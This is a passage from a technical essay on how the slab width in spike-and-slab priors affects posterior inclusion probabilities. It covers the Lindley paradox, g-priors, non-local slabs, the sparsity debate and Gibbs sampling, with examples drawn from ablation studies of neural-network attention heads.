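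Lovric considers this a serious defect in Bayes factors, since two analysts with the same data can reach opposite conclusions just by choosing different slab scales. In one example with 50 observations and an estimate two standard errors from zero, a slab with a standard deviation of 0.8 favors an effect, and one with a standard deviation of 1.5 favors no effect. At even prior odds, though, the two PIPs are about 0.55 and 0.40, so neither analyst has learned much. The slab variance at which the conclusion flips also grows roughly as $e^{z^2}$, where $z$ is the estimate's distance from zero in standard errors. With 200 runs, the flip comes at a slab standard deviation of about 6.4 when $z = 3$ and about 211 when $z = 4$, so only a very careless choice of slab would hide a strong effect.

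In larger samples, the decision flips at a smaller slab standard deviation, because an estimate the same number of standard errors from zero is a smaller effect. In another of Lovric's examples, 5,000 observations yield an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the flip point is at a slab standard deviation of only 0.09. The data favor no effect by 20.7 to 1 when the slab standard deviation is 2, but slightly favor an effect when it is 0.05. Lovric also tried slabs with heavier tails than the normal, and the decision flipped in the same way.

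### The Lindley–Bartlett paradox

As $c$ grows, the PIP of any fixed estimate tends to zero, however many standard errors the estimate is from zero. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, Bartlett's paradox or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Dennis Lindley published it in 1957, and *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) credits Bartlett with a crucial correction that year.

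The cause is an extreme form of the penalty for spreading probability widely. With a standard deviation of 1, the slab puts about 11 percent of its probability on effects between 0.06 and 0.34, the range within two standard errors of the estimate. With a standard deviation of 100, it puts about 0.1 percent there. The slab hypothesis then predicts a huge effect, probably tens of times the noise or more. An estimate of 0.2 is somewhat surprising if the true effect is zero, but far more surprising under that prediction.

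*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) distinguishes two readings of the result. In the first, the slab stays fixed and the sample grows while the estimate stays the same number of standard errors from zero. With 16,818 observations, an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero and $c = 1$, a conventional test rejects "no effect" at the 5 percent level, while the Bayesian calculation gives "no effect" a probability of 95 percent. In the second, the data stay fixed and the slab widens. The two are mathematically equivalent because the sample size and the slab variance enter the formula only through their product.

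Robert isn't troubled by the first reading. If there is a real effect, its distance from zero in standard errors grows with the sample, so the PIP ends up at 1 as it should. He doesn't find the second reading paradoxical either, because someone who is completely undecided about the size of an effect has given no alternative to "no effect" that the data could support. This seems logically right, but it doesn't help much if a researcher chose a wide slab to be neutral. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) calls the wide-slab version a real problem in practice, because it can leave a test with very little power to detect anything. The limiting case is an improper slab, which is flat over the whole number line and has an infinite total. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses the paradox to show that such a slab can favor "no effect" whatever the data, and concludes that such tests need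 carefully calibrated proper priors.

Once the slab is much wider than the standard error, the Bayes factor is approximately

$$\text{BF} \approx \frac{e^{z^2/2}}{\sqrt{N s^2 c}}.$$

Multiplying the slab's standard deviation by ten therefore divides the posterior odds by ten, the same effect as dividing the prior odds by ten. Someone who sets $\omega = 1/2$ and $c = 100$ gets almost the same PIP for the estimate of 0.2 as someone who sets $c = 1$ and starts from odds of ten to one against inclusion. Choosing $\omega$ carefully makes little sense if the researcher then leaves $c$ at a software default.

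### Why the estimates look stable

A researcher who checks only the estimated coefficients may miss the problem. If a component is in the model, the posterior mean of its effect is the least-squares estimate multiplied by $x/(1+x)$. For an estimate of 0.2, the posterior mean is 0.178 with $c = 0.04$, 0.199 with $c = 1$, and 0.200 with either of the wider slabs. Between $c = 1$ and $c = 10{,}000$, the posterior mean changes by half a percent, while the Bayes factor falls by a factor of 98.

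Two wide slabs can give essentially the same estimates but very different Bayes factors. Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras (2012) explain why in *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions*. The posterior for a coefficient depends on the slab's shape near the data, where a wide slab is nearly flat. Widening the slab lowers its height, but the height cancels when the posterior is rescaled to total 1. It does not cancel in the Bayes factor, because the spike hypothesis has no matching factor.

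A blog post, *Bayesian variable selection in multiple regression* (2014), uses real data to predict the average SAT score in each US state from spending per pupil and the percentage of students who take the exam. With a slab standard deviation of 10, the model with only the percentage has a posterior probability of about 64 percent, and the model with both variables has nearly all the rest. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of the percentage-only model drops to about 17 percent. The estimated coefficients hardly change. The PIP of spending rises from roughly 0.36 to roughly 0.83, so its odds increase about ninefold, close to the tenfold change that the approximation predicts. Spending crosses the cutoff of one half, but the percentage taking the exam ranks first under both slabs.

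The stability applies only to the effect of a component that is already in the model. Averaging over inclusion and exclusion multiplies the estimate by the PIP, so for an estimate of 0.2 the average falls from 0.16 with $c = 1$ to 0.007 with $c = 10{,}000$. An analysis that reports only this average can miss an effect. Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression*, fitted a spike-and-slab regression in two economic applications, and in both the posterior for the coefficient of interest collapsed to a single point at zero. After a correction step, they found a significant effect in one of the two. They did not trace the collapse to the width of the slab, so the example shows only that a low PIP can completely hide an estimate.

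### When the order is safe

Someone who wants to know which heads to inspect first needs only an order, and an order can be much more robust than a decision. Suppose the columns of switches are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and all components share the same $\omega$ and $c$. Then $x$ is the same for all of them, and the formula for the log-odds becomes

$$\log\frac{\text{PIP}_j}{1 - \text{PIP}_j} = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{x}{1+x}\,z_j^2.$$

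The multiplier of $z_j^2$ is positive for every slab variance, so a component with a larger absolute estimate has a higher PIP whatever the slab. Changing $c$ moves only the cutoff, not the ranking. Learning a shared $\omega$ from the data also preserves the ranking, because it changes every component's prior odds in the same way. Only separate prior probabilities for individual components could change the ranking.

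By the same argument, the PIP ranks components exactly as the absolute least-squares coefficients and the p-values do under these conditions, so a researcher who needs only a ranking could skip the prior. A very wide slab pushes the PIPs of all but the strongest components towards zero, and a very narrow one pushes all PIPs towards $\omega$. The gaps between PIPs shrink in both cases, so if the PIPs come from random sampling, small errors could change the ranking even though it is fixed in theory.

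Ablation studies with random masks often come close to meeting these conditions because the researcher can switch off every component at the same rate, as Shah and colleagues did with image classifiers.

### When the order reverses

Suppose a researcher does 2,000 runs and switches component A off in half of them but component B off in only about 1 percent, or 20 runs. If a switch is off in a share $p$ of the runs, its variance is $p(1-p)$, so A's column has a variance of 0.25 and B's about 0.01. The columns are uncorrelated, the noise variance is 1, and this time the researcher doesn't standardize the columns.

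| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Standard error | 0.045 | 0.22 |
| $z^2$ | 8 | 7.5 |
| PIP, $c = 0.01$ | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| PIP, $c = 0.1$ | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| PIP, $c = 1$ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| PIP, $c = 10$ | 0.44 | 0.75 |

A ranks first with the narrowest slab and B ranks first with the two widest. They swap ranks at a slab variance of about 0.1. With $c = 10$, a cutoff of one half keeps B and drops A, even though A's estimate is slightly further from zero in standard errors.

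Both orders make sense given the effect sizes each slab assumes. With $c = 0.01$, typical effects are around 0.1. A's estimate of 0.13 fits this well. B's estimate of 0.61 is far too large, and with a standard error of 0.22, an effect of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from none in the 20 runs without B, so the calculation attributes most of B's estimate to noise. With $c = 1$, typical effects are around 1. B's estimate is then ordinary, while A's measurement is precise enough to show that A's effect, if it has one, is unusually small for this slab.

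A very narrow slab ranks components by $s_j^2(z_j^2 - 1)$, which favors those that the researcher switched often. A very wide slab ranks them by $z_j^2 - \log s_j^2$, which favors those switched seldom. A's column has 25 times the variance of B's, and the logarithm of 25 is about 3.2, so a wide slab can put B ahead only if A's $z^2$ exceeds B's by less than 3.2. If A's estimate had been 3.5 standard errors from zero ($z^2 = 12.25$), A would have stayed ahead. These reversals affect components with similar evidence and won't move an idle component to the top of the list.

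Geneticists encounter the same problem when they test many genetic variants, because the columns for rarer variants have less variance. *Abundant Parent-of-origin Effect eQTL*, a study of gene expression, notes that Bayes factors and p-values rank variants of equal frequency in the same order, but that rare variants may have significant p-values without significant Bayes factors. The study counts this as an advantage because it reduces false positives. In the example with A and B, the narrow slab has the same effect. *Novel Bayes Factors That Capture Expert Uncertainty in Prior Density Specification* (Spencer, Cox and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single slab variance in one widely used Bayes factor with a distribution of variances, out of concern about that Bayes factor's sensitivity.

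One choice of slab always ranks components in the same order as their p-values. *Practical Issues in Imputation-Based Association Mapping* reports that p-values rank variants in the same order as a particular Bayes factor, and *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* credits Wakefield with working out the assumptions that make the two orders agree. In the formula above, agreement requires every component to have the same $x$, so each component's slab variance must be proportional to the square of its standard error. The g-slab, one of the priors that Malsiner-Walli and Wagner compare, has this property when the columns are uncorrelated. Standardizing the columns before applying a common slab has the same effect.

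With such a slab, A ranks above B at every width, but B's slab must have a standard deviation five times as large as A's. The researcher then has to expect a larger effect from B merely because the experiment switched B off less often. This is an odd assumption, since how often a researcher chose to ablate a head isn't evidence of how much the head matters. It seems better to give the components' columns equal variances from the start, where the design allows it. That is harder for SAE latents, which are inactive on most inputs. Setting a latent to zero changes nothing on an input where it was already zero, so a rarely active latent resembles B however the researcher draws the masks. Correlated columns can also reverse a ranking, for separate reasons involving overlap between components.

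### Real analyses

Malsiner-Walli and Wagner showed how PIPs fall as the slab widens, using data from 231 psychiatric patients. They wanted to find out which of 27 variables affected the change in the patients' HDL cholesterol during treatment. With a Dirac spike, independent normal slabs and $c = 1$, four variables had PIPs above one half: HDL at admission (1.00), two drugs labeled F (0.81) and J (0.68), and body mass index (0.62). They then raised $c$ to 2.5, 5 and 10, and plotted the falling PIPs. Under the approximation for wide slabs, a tenfold increase in $c$ should divide the odds by about 3.2, which would take drug F to 0.57, drug J to 0.40 and body mass index to 0.34. These figures assume uncorrelated variables and a fixed $\omega$, neither of which is quite true of the patient data, but they suggest that the tenfold increase could cut the number of selected variables from four to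 two.

In the same data, when Malsiner-Walli and Wagner replaced the independent slabs with a g-slab of matching width, the PIP of drug F fell to 0.49 and that of drug J to 0.29, while that of body mass index fell only to 0.34 and overtook drug J. They had standardized the measured variables but only centered the yes-or-no variables for drugs, so the columns had unequal variances. The ranking changed in the direction we would expect from the example with A and B if few patients took drug J. This is weak evidence, because the gaps between drug J and body mass index are only 0.05 and 0.06, and correlations between the variables also lower PIPs under a g-slab.

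In another study, the same three variables ranked highest at every slab width tested. *Modeling Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Obesity in Italian Regions Via Bayesian Beta Regression* (Rota, Argiento and Cameletti, 2025) analyzed obesity rates in 20 regions over 13 years, using 32 candidate variables and a continuous spike. Rota and colleagues repeated the analysis with slab standard deviations of about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Life expectancy, life expectancy in good health, and the share of overweight people had the three highest PIPs every time. PIPs were highest overall with the narrowest slab and lowest with the widest. With the narrowest slab, a fourth variable, eating dinner as the main meal, rose slightly above 0.7. Rota and colleagues conclude that the ranking is highly robust, but their evidence is strongest for the top three. It also does not isolate the effect of the slab, because they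 widened the spike in proportion, which raised the threshold below which an effect counts as negligible from 0.0001 to 0.1.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya, 2026) reports a much larger shift. Its model explains the activity of 1,213 genes in 97 breast tumors by a small number of shared patterns. The model starts from 30 candidate patterns, uses a spike-and-slab prior for the link between each pattern and each gene, and merges identical candidates. The most probable number of distinct patterns remaining was 8 with a slab variance of 1.0, 13 with 0.3, and 25 with 0.1. These counts are not PIPs, but they show how the slab can affect a decision about model size.

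Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya prefer the answer of 8 patterns, partly because those patterns match known breast cancer biology. They regard most of the additional patterns found with a slab variance of 0.3 as subdivisions of the original 8, and describe 13 as the middle of a broad posterior. But one additional pattern, built around the cancer gene HER2, matched none of the original 8. With a slab variance of 1.0, every retained sample in the main run had exactly 8 patterns, so the 95 percent credible interval for the number of patterns runs from 8 to 8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the slab variance, and both of the other slabs led to answers well outside it.

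## How should the slab be chosen?

Most rules for choosing a slab either fix its width by convention or take it from the data. Others change a different part of the prior so the width matters less.

### One observation's worth of information

A widely used convention is Zellner's g-prior, which Liang, Paulo and colleagues (2008), in *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, review in detail. It draws the coefficients of the included components from

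$$\beta \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; g\,\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}\right),$$

where $X$ holds the included components' columns of switches. If the columns are uncorrelated, each component's slab variance is $g\sigma^2/(Ns^2)$. The number $g$ is then the same as $x$ in the earlier formulas, the slab variance divided by the variance of the estimate.

The usual choice is $g = N$, which makes the prior contain as much information as one run. An estimate from $N$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/(Ns^2)$, so an estimate from a single run would have variance $\sigma^2/s^2$, which is the slab variance when $g = N$. With standardized columns this means $c = 1$, the value in most of the examples so far. At even prior odds, the PIP passes one half when $z^2$ exceeds roughly $\log N$, which is also the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common score for comparing models.

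Liang and colleagues list two other conventions, $g = d^2$ and the larger of $N$ and $d^2$. With 1,024 heads, 2,000 runs, uncorrelated columns and even prior odds, a head needs an estimate 2.8 standard errors from zero to pass under $g = N$, and about six idle heads would pass by chance. Under $g = d^2$ it needs 3.7 standard errors, and on average 0.2 idle heads would pass. Setting $g = d^2$ divides the odds by about $d$, so the slab already corrects for multiplicity, and someone who also lowers $\omega$ to reflect the expected number of heads is correcting twice.

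The main weakness of these rules is that they contain no information about how large effects are. Suppose a researcher averages each run's output over 100 prompts instead of using one. If all the noise came from the prompts, $\sigma$ and the slab's standard deviation would both fall tenfold, even though the heads' behavior had not changed.

### A prior on the width

A fixed $g$ has another fault when the noise variance is unknown. Liang and colleagues show that as a model's fit becomes perfect, its Bayes factor against the empty model approaches a finite limit of $(1+g)^{(N-k-1)/2}$ for $N$ runs and $k$ components. They call this the information paradox. With eight runs, three components and $g = 8$, the limit is 81. With hundreds of runs and few components the limit is enormous, so the paradox matters mainly in small studies.

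Their remedy is to treat $g$ as unknown and average over a prior on it. They propose a family called the hyper-g prior, one member of which has the density $\tfrac12(1+g)^{-3/2}$. For a single component with known noise, averaging the Bayes factor over this density gives

$$\text{BF} = \frac{e^{z^2/2} - 1}{z^2}.$$

The Bayes factor no longer depends on the slab variance. An estimate of 0.2 from 200 runs ($z^2 = 8$) has a Bayes factor of 6.7 and, at even prior odds, a PIP of 0.87. But for a given $z$, the Bayes factor no longer depends on the number of runs either, so an estimate of exactly zero has a Bayes factor of one half however many runs produced it. This prior can never provide much evidence that a component does nothing, which makes it a poor choice for negative findings.

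An older mixture, the Zellner–Siow prior, avoids this by letting typical values of $g$ grow with $N$. Its slab is a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. Heavy tails keep the prior from pulling strong effects towards zero, but they make little difference to the Bayes factor of weak effects, which depends mostly on the slab's height near zero. For the estimate of 0.2, a Cauchy slab with a scale of 1 gives a PIP of 0.75, compared with 0.79 for the normal slab.

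In a simulation with 50 observations and 15 candidate variables, Dellaportas and colleagues found that the hyper-g prior gave stable model probabilities over a wide range of settings, while those from a fixed $g$ changed with the setting. The hyper-g prior also spread probability over more models, so its most probable models had lower probabilities. *Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (Feser and Evangelou, 2026) learns the width by placing a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on the ratio of the spike's scale to the slab's, and estimates the noise at the same time.

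Mixtures of g-priors have a more serious problem when one component dominates, which *Block Hyper-g Priors in Bayesian Regression* (2014) calls the conditional Lindley paradox. All components share one $g$, and a very large effect raises it, making the slab far too wide for the other components. Suppose one head has an estimate of 5 and another has the familiar 0.2, each from 200 runs. With its own best slab, the weaker head would have a Bayes factor of 11.7. With known noise, the best-fitting shared $g$ is the average of the two heads' $z^2$ values minus one, or about 2,500, which reduces the weaker head's Bayes factor to 1.1. If the dominant head's estimate is 20 instead, the weaker head's Bayes factor falls to 0.27, even though its own data haven't changed.

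*Dirichlet process mixtures of block g priors for model selection and prediction* (2024) explains that changing the prior on a shared $g$ cannot fix this, and that the remedy is to give different blocks of coefficients their own $g$. In a network, the blocks might be layers, or heads and neurons. Separate values of $g$ help a weak component only if the dominant one is in another block. A further step is to give every component its own random variance, which is equivalent to using independent heavy-tailed slabs.

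### Estimating the width from all components

Empirical Bayes can choose the slab the same way it chooses $\omega$, by picking the slab that makes the data most probable. Liang and colleagues describe a local version, which estimates a separate $g$ for each model, and a global version, which estimates one $g$ for all models.

For a model with one component and known noise, the local estimate is $z^2 - 1$, or zero if that is negative. This is the most favorable slab from the previous section. Because it is fitted to the same component it is used to judge, the Bayes factor can never fall below 1. At even prior odds, every component therefore has a PIP of at least one half, even if its estimate is exactly zero.

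The global version is much safer. With 1,024 heads, each head has only a little influence on the slab used to test it, and the heads with clear effects indicate the typical size of real effects. The method still treats the estimated width as known exactly, which is risky when only a few effects are real. One dominant head can also distort the estimate, because all the heads share a single $g$. Liang and colleagues note that many Bayesians object to the approach in principle, because it doesn't correspond to any prior that someone could have held before seeing the data.

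### Changing the prior odds instead

Dellaportas and colleagues start from the concern that a moderate slab may be good for choosing between models but too narrow for estimating coefficients. In a regression of electricity output on wind speed with 25 observations, the evidence for an effect was so strong that its posterior probability stayed near 1 even with a slab variance of $10^{28}$. But the posterior for the coefficients changed markedly between the unit-information slab and wider ones. When they added three near-copies of wind speed, predictions were also much worse with the unit-information slab than with wider ones.

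They therefore let the analyst choose a wide slab and raise the prior odds to compensate. In the notation used here, each component's prior odds become

$$\frac{\omega}{1-\omega} = k\sqrt{c},$$

where $k$ is a baseline that the analyst sets. Since a wide slab divides the Bayes factor by $\sqrt{c}$, the two cancel, and the posterior odds are approximately $k\,e^{z^2/2}/\sqrt{Ns^2}$. With $k = 1$, the estimate of 0.2 has a PIP of 0.70 at $c = 0.04$ and 0.79 at $c = 1$, 100 and 10,000. With $\omega$ fixed at one half, the PIP fell from 0.92 to 0.04 over the same range.

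One of their justifications is that widening the slab reduces the prior probability that a component is included and has an effect close to zero, and raising $\omega$ restores it. But $\omega$ then no longer describes how many components matter. With $k = 1$ and $c = 10{,}000$, $\omega$ is 0.99. Someone who expects five of 1,024 heads to matter when $c = 1$ would have to expect about 337 after widening the slab to $c = 10{,}000$. Dellaportas and colleagues concede that making $\omega$ depend on the slab's width may seem alien. The rule also requires choosing $k$, so it replaces an arbitrary width with a choice of penalty, though a penalty is at least easier to compare with standard criteria such as BIC.

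A result can stay the same across slab variances and still be wrong. In the simulation with 15 candidates, only the fourth and fifth variables had real effects. With the adjusted odds, the most probable model was the same for every slab variance above 1, but it included the twelfth variable along with those two.

### Slabs that vanish at zero

A normal slab is highest at zero, so the hypothesis "this component has an effect" gives most weight to effects that are barely there. Valen Johnson and David Rossell proposed non-local slabs, whose density is zero at zero. The simplest multiplies a normal density by the squared effect:

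$$p(\beta_j) = \frac{\beta_j^2}{c\,\sigma^2}\;\mathcal{N}(\beta_j;\,0,\,c\,\sigma^2).$$

It has two peaks, at $\pm\sigma\sqrt{2c}$, so the researcher can place them at the effect size that would matter. For one component with known noise, the Bayes factor is that of the normal slab with the same $c$, multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+x}\left(1 + z^2\,\frac{x}{1+x}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, setting $c = 0.02$ puts the peaks at 0.2. The table compares this slab with a normal slab of the same overall variance (0.06), again with 200 runs, standardized columns and even prior odds.

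| Estimate | PIP, normal slab | PIP, non-local slab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The non-local slab lowers the PIPs of idle components while still detecting the effect of 0.2. It also accumulates evidence of absence much faster, because the Bayes factor at an estimate of zero shrinks as $N^{-3/2}$ instead of $N^{-1/2}$. Lowering the PIP of a component with an estimate of zero to 0.01 takes about 1,020 runs with the non-local slab and about 163,000 with the normal one. The non-local slab is therefore well suited to showing that a model does not rely on a component.

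The slab deliberately disfavors components whose true effects are well below the peaks, so the peaks have to reflect a judgment about how large an effect must be to matter. Mistakes in the width also change the results more. Once the slab is wide, multiplying its standard deviation by ten divides the posterior odds by about 1,000, compared with ten for a normal slab. With $c = 1$, which puts the peaks at 1.4, the estimate of 0.2 has a PIP of only 0.14.

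### The "illusion of sparsity"

Economists have tested what happens when an analysis learns both the slab variance and $\omega$ from real data. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, wanted to know whether a few predictors are enough to forecast economic outcomes, or whether many predictors each contribute a little. They used a Dirac spike and a normal slab, with a uniform prior on $\omega$. For the slab variance, they put a uniform prior on the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. With standardized predictors, that share is

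$$R^2 = \frac{\omega\, d\, c}{\omega\, d\, c + 1}.$$

For a given $R^2$, including more predictors makes the slab narrower. The prior therefore allows a few large effects or many small ones, without favoring either.

They applied it to six well-known data sets, covering US industrial production, economic growth across countries, the US equity premium, individual stock returns, state murder rates and court rulings on government seizure of property. Only the murder data clearly supported a sparse model. One variable out of 284, squared income, had a PIP of 0.65, and the next highest was about 0.10. The growth and court data favored including every predictor, and the equity data left $\omega$ very uncertain. For industrial production, the most probable $\omega$ was about 0.23, or 30 of 130 predictors, but no particular set of 30 stood out.

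Giannone and colleagues concluded that economic data often appear sparse only because analysts assume in advance that few predictors matter. As evidence, they showed that in simulations their method usually recovered the true share of real effects, though it tended to find too few when the predictors explained very little. Averaging over all models also generally predicted new observations better than averaging over models with at most five or ten predictors, except in the murder data. They acknowledged that the method might do badly if real effects did not follow a normal distribution, but a slab that mixed two normal distributions gave them similar results.

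In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) responded to an earlier version of the paper by rerunning five of the six analyses, all but the one on stock returns. They first added two columns of random numbers to each data set. The PIPs of these random columns were below 0.04 in the murder data and between 0.12 and 0.21 in the production and court data. But they were 0.56 and 0.55 in the growth data, and 0.71 and 0.48 in the equity data, where one random column ranked third out of 18 predictors. Fava and Lopes drew the random columns only once per data set, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

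They then replaced the normal slab with a Student-t slab, which has heavier tails. With four degrees of freedom, the heaviest tails they tried, the number of the court data's 138 predictors with a PIP above one half fell from 106 to 30. In the production data, only seven of 130 predictors exceeded that threshold, few enough that an economist could reasonably call the model sparse. In the murder data, the same single variable stood out under every slab.

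Heavier tails had mixed results. Fava and Lopes also simulated 68 observations with 16 predictors, three of which had real effects. At low noise, every slab found the right three. At a noise standard deviation of 2.25, the normal slab wrongly included two predictors with no effect, while the heavier-tailed slab with four degrees of freedom excluded both but missed one of the real effects.

Fava and Lopes think the normal slab makes a predictor with a tiny coefficient almost indistinguishable from an excluded one, so the PIPs come out too high. They object that the finding of density depends on the slab's shape. They do not claim that the economy is sparse, and they agree that nobody should assume sparsity without evidence. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) studied a different class of forecasting models and also found that the estimated sparsity varied strongly with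 the prior.

Random columns can have high PIPs when the estimated $\omega$ is high and the slab is narrow, because the Bayes factor of a weak predictor then stays close to 1 and its PIP stays close to $\omega$. In that case, a PIP of 0.55 mostly reflects what the analysis inferred about the other predictors. The ranking of the PIPs can still be informative, since the two random columns in the growth data came fifth and sixth from the bottom out of 62.

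The same thing could easily happen with ablations. Nearly every component of a network has some small effect, so an analysis with a Dirac spike that learns both $\omega$ and $c$ could settle on a narrow slab and an $\omega$ near 1. Every PIP would then be high, and the PIPs wouldn't show which components matter. Unlike economists working with historical data, though, researchers who ablate components can collect more data.

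### Withholding a verdict

If several priors are reasonable, a researcher can compute the PIP under each and draw a conclusion only when the results agree. Basu, Troffaes and Einbeck, in *Bayesian Adaptive Selection Under Prior Ignorance*, do this for a range of prior inclusion probabilities $\omega$. They call a variable active if its posterior odds exceed 1 across the whole range, inactive if the odds are always below 1, and indeterminate otherwise. The odds increase with $\omega$, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

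One simulation had 100 observations and 100 variables, six of which had strong effects. With $\omega$ between 0.1 and 0.9 and a slab standard deviation of 1, the analysis classified all six as active and 62 of the 94 idle variables as inactive, leaving 32 undecided. When the range was widened to 0.05 to 0.95, all 94 idle variables became undecided. Even an estimate of exactly zero has a Bayes factor of about 0.1 in this setting, which can't overcome the prior odds of 19 to 1 at $\omega = 0.95$. A range wide enough to satisfy every critic may therefore produce no negative findings.

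Basu and colleagues kept the slab fixed within each analysis, and the verdicts changed when they tried other widths. In a second simulation, 20 mild effects were all indeterminate when the slab's standard deviation was 1 and all active when it was 5. It seems natural to vary the slab over a range as well. Checking only the ends of that range is not enough, because the Bayes factor can peak between them. At even prior odds, the estimate of 0.2 has a PIP between 0.79 and 0.92 for any $c$ from 0.04 to 1, so a researcher who accepts that range can include the component. Extending the range to $c = 100$ lowers the minimum PIP to 0.28, which makes the component indeterminate.

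### Setting a slab from pilot ablations

Ablation studies often measure the log-probability of the correct answer, so a researcher can decide what counts as a small effect by converting it to a change in probability. A head that adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm when switched on raises the probability by about 10 percent, and one that adds 0.69 doubles it. The total drop in log-probability when every head is off also helps in choosing the slab's width. If that drop is 6, a slab with a standard deviation of 10 is hard to defend.

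A pilot study can narrow the choice further. Suppose a model has 100 heads and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5. A pilot with 400 balanced masks estimates each head's effect with a standard error of 0.15. If no head had any effect, the squared estimates would average about $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. If they instead average 0.0401, the difference of 0.0176 estimates the variance of the true effects across all heads, including those with no effect. Under the prior, this variance equals $\omega$ times the slab variance.

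The pilot thus estimates the product fairly directly but gives much less information about the two factors. The economists had the same problem, because a few large effects can have the same total variance as many small ones. The table shows what each split would mean in a main study with 2,000 new masks and a standard error of 0.067.

| Share of heads that matter ($\omega$) | Slab standard deviation | PIP, estimate 0.1 | PIP, estimate 0.2 | PIP, estimate 0.3 |
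|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.995 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.9996 |

All four priors include a head with an estimate of 0.3 and exclude one with 0.1. For an estimate of 0.2, the PIP ranges from 0.11 to 0.95 depending on the prior, so the report should give that range and no verdict. The individual pilot estimates may rule out some of the priors. Two heads with effects near 0.94 would be about six standard errors from zero in the pilot, while fifty heads with effects near 0.19 would mostly be indistinguishable from noise. More masks would also help, since an estimate that stayed at 0.2 after 8,000 runs would have a PIP close to 1 under every prior.

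The pilot should switch heads off at the same rate as the main study, because a head's effect can depend on which others are running. The researcher should also check which heads produce the excess variance. In this example, a single head with an effect of 1.3 could account for all of it, and a slab based on that head would be too wide for the others.

Setting the slab from the main data, rather than from a pilot, does more harm the more closely the slab follows each component. A single width estimated from 100 heads usually does little harm, but estimating a separate width for each head rules out negative findings, as with local empirical Bayes. The most harmful version is probably the informal one, in which a researcher looks at the PIPs and then adjusts the slab until the circuit looks right. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the slab, or a range of slabs, before the main runs.

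If the researcher uses each head's pilot estimate as the prior for that head, the main regression must exclude the pilot runs, or it will count them twice. The pilot's size also matters. Dellaportas and colleagues built a prior for the wind-speed data by updating a very wide one on imaginary training samples. The posterior hardly changed when these samples had three observations, but it changed dramatically when they had 20, nearly as many as the 25 real observations. A pilot that sets only the shared width avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't favor any particular head.

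## Can the probabilities be computed reliably?

Every PIP in the examples so far came from a formula or from adding up eight models. A study of real heads or neurons rarely meets the conditions for the formula, and each added component doubles the number of models. With normal slabs, a computer can calculate the exact marginal likelihood of any single model (the probability of the data under the model, averaged over its possible coefficients). At a million models per second, the full sum would take 18 minutes for 30 components, 13 days for 40 and about 36 years for 50. Van den Bergh, Clyde and colleagues (2026) add in *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets* that the marginal likelihood has no closed formula outside a few special cases, so every term of the sum has to be approximated.

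The standard alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long chain of random draws, each depending on the one before. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each model in proportion to that model's posterior probability. A component's PIP is then roughly the share of draws that include it.

### One sweep with a Dirac spike

A Gibbs sampler is a form of MCMC that redraws one unknown at a time, given the current values of all the others. With a Dirac spike, a naive Gibbs sampler never switches a component between included and excluded. If a component's current coefficient is 0.2, the spike cannot have produced it, so the indicator has to be 1. The next coefficient then comes from the slab and is again not exactly zero. An excluded component stays excluded because its coefficient is exactly zero, and a slab almost never produces an exact zero.

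The solution is to integrate out the coefficients, which means averaging over all their possible values before drawing the indicators. One sweep of the sampler that Malsiner-Walli and Wagner describe has four steps:

1. Take the components in random order. For each one, compare the marginal likelihoods of the current model with and without it, and redraw its indicator.
2. Draw the noise variance and the intercept, given the resulting model.
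3. Draw $\omega$ from its Beta distribution, given the number of included components.
4. Draw the coefficients of the included components, and set the rest to zero.

The first step includes component $j$ with probability

$$P(\gamma_j = 1 \mid \text{other indicators, data}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\omega}{\omega} R_j}, \qquad R_j = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{model without } j)}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{model with } j)}.$$

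$R_j$ is one divided by the Bayes factor for component $j$, so in the three-component case with even prior odds, each sweep includes C with probability 0.31. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner average these probabilities over the sweeps instead of counting inclusions, which estimates the same PIP with less noise.

Step 1 requires a marginal-likelihood ratio for every component in every sweep. *A Symmetric Random Scan Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Fully Bayesian Variable Selection* (Chung, 2026) gives update formulas that make each ratio quick to compute. They use a matrix with one row for each component in the model, so the computation stays small as long as few components are included. Adding a component changes the log marginal likelihood by half of a signal minus a penalty, as in the formula for one component, except that the signal now measures only what the included components leave unexplained.

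Chung also redraws only a small random subset of indicators in each iteration, and picks those highly correlated with the output more often. This does not bias the result as long as every indicator has some chance of being picked, but the chain may need more iterations. In simulations with 100,000 predictors, the method found all the real effects, and more than 76 percent of its selections were correct. These results show that the method selects predictors well, which is easier than estimating intermediate PIPs accurately.

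### One sweep with a continuous spike

A continuous spike can produce any coefficient, so the sampler can leave the coefficients in. It draws all of them together from a normal distribution, given the indicators, and then redraws each indicator by looking only at that component's own coefficient:

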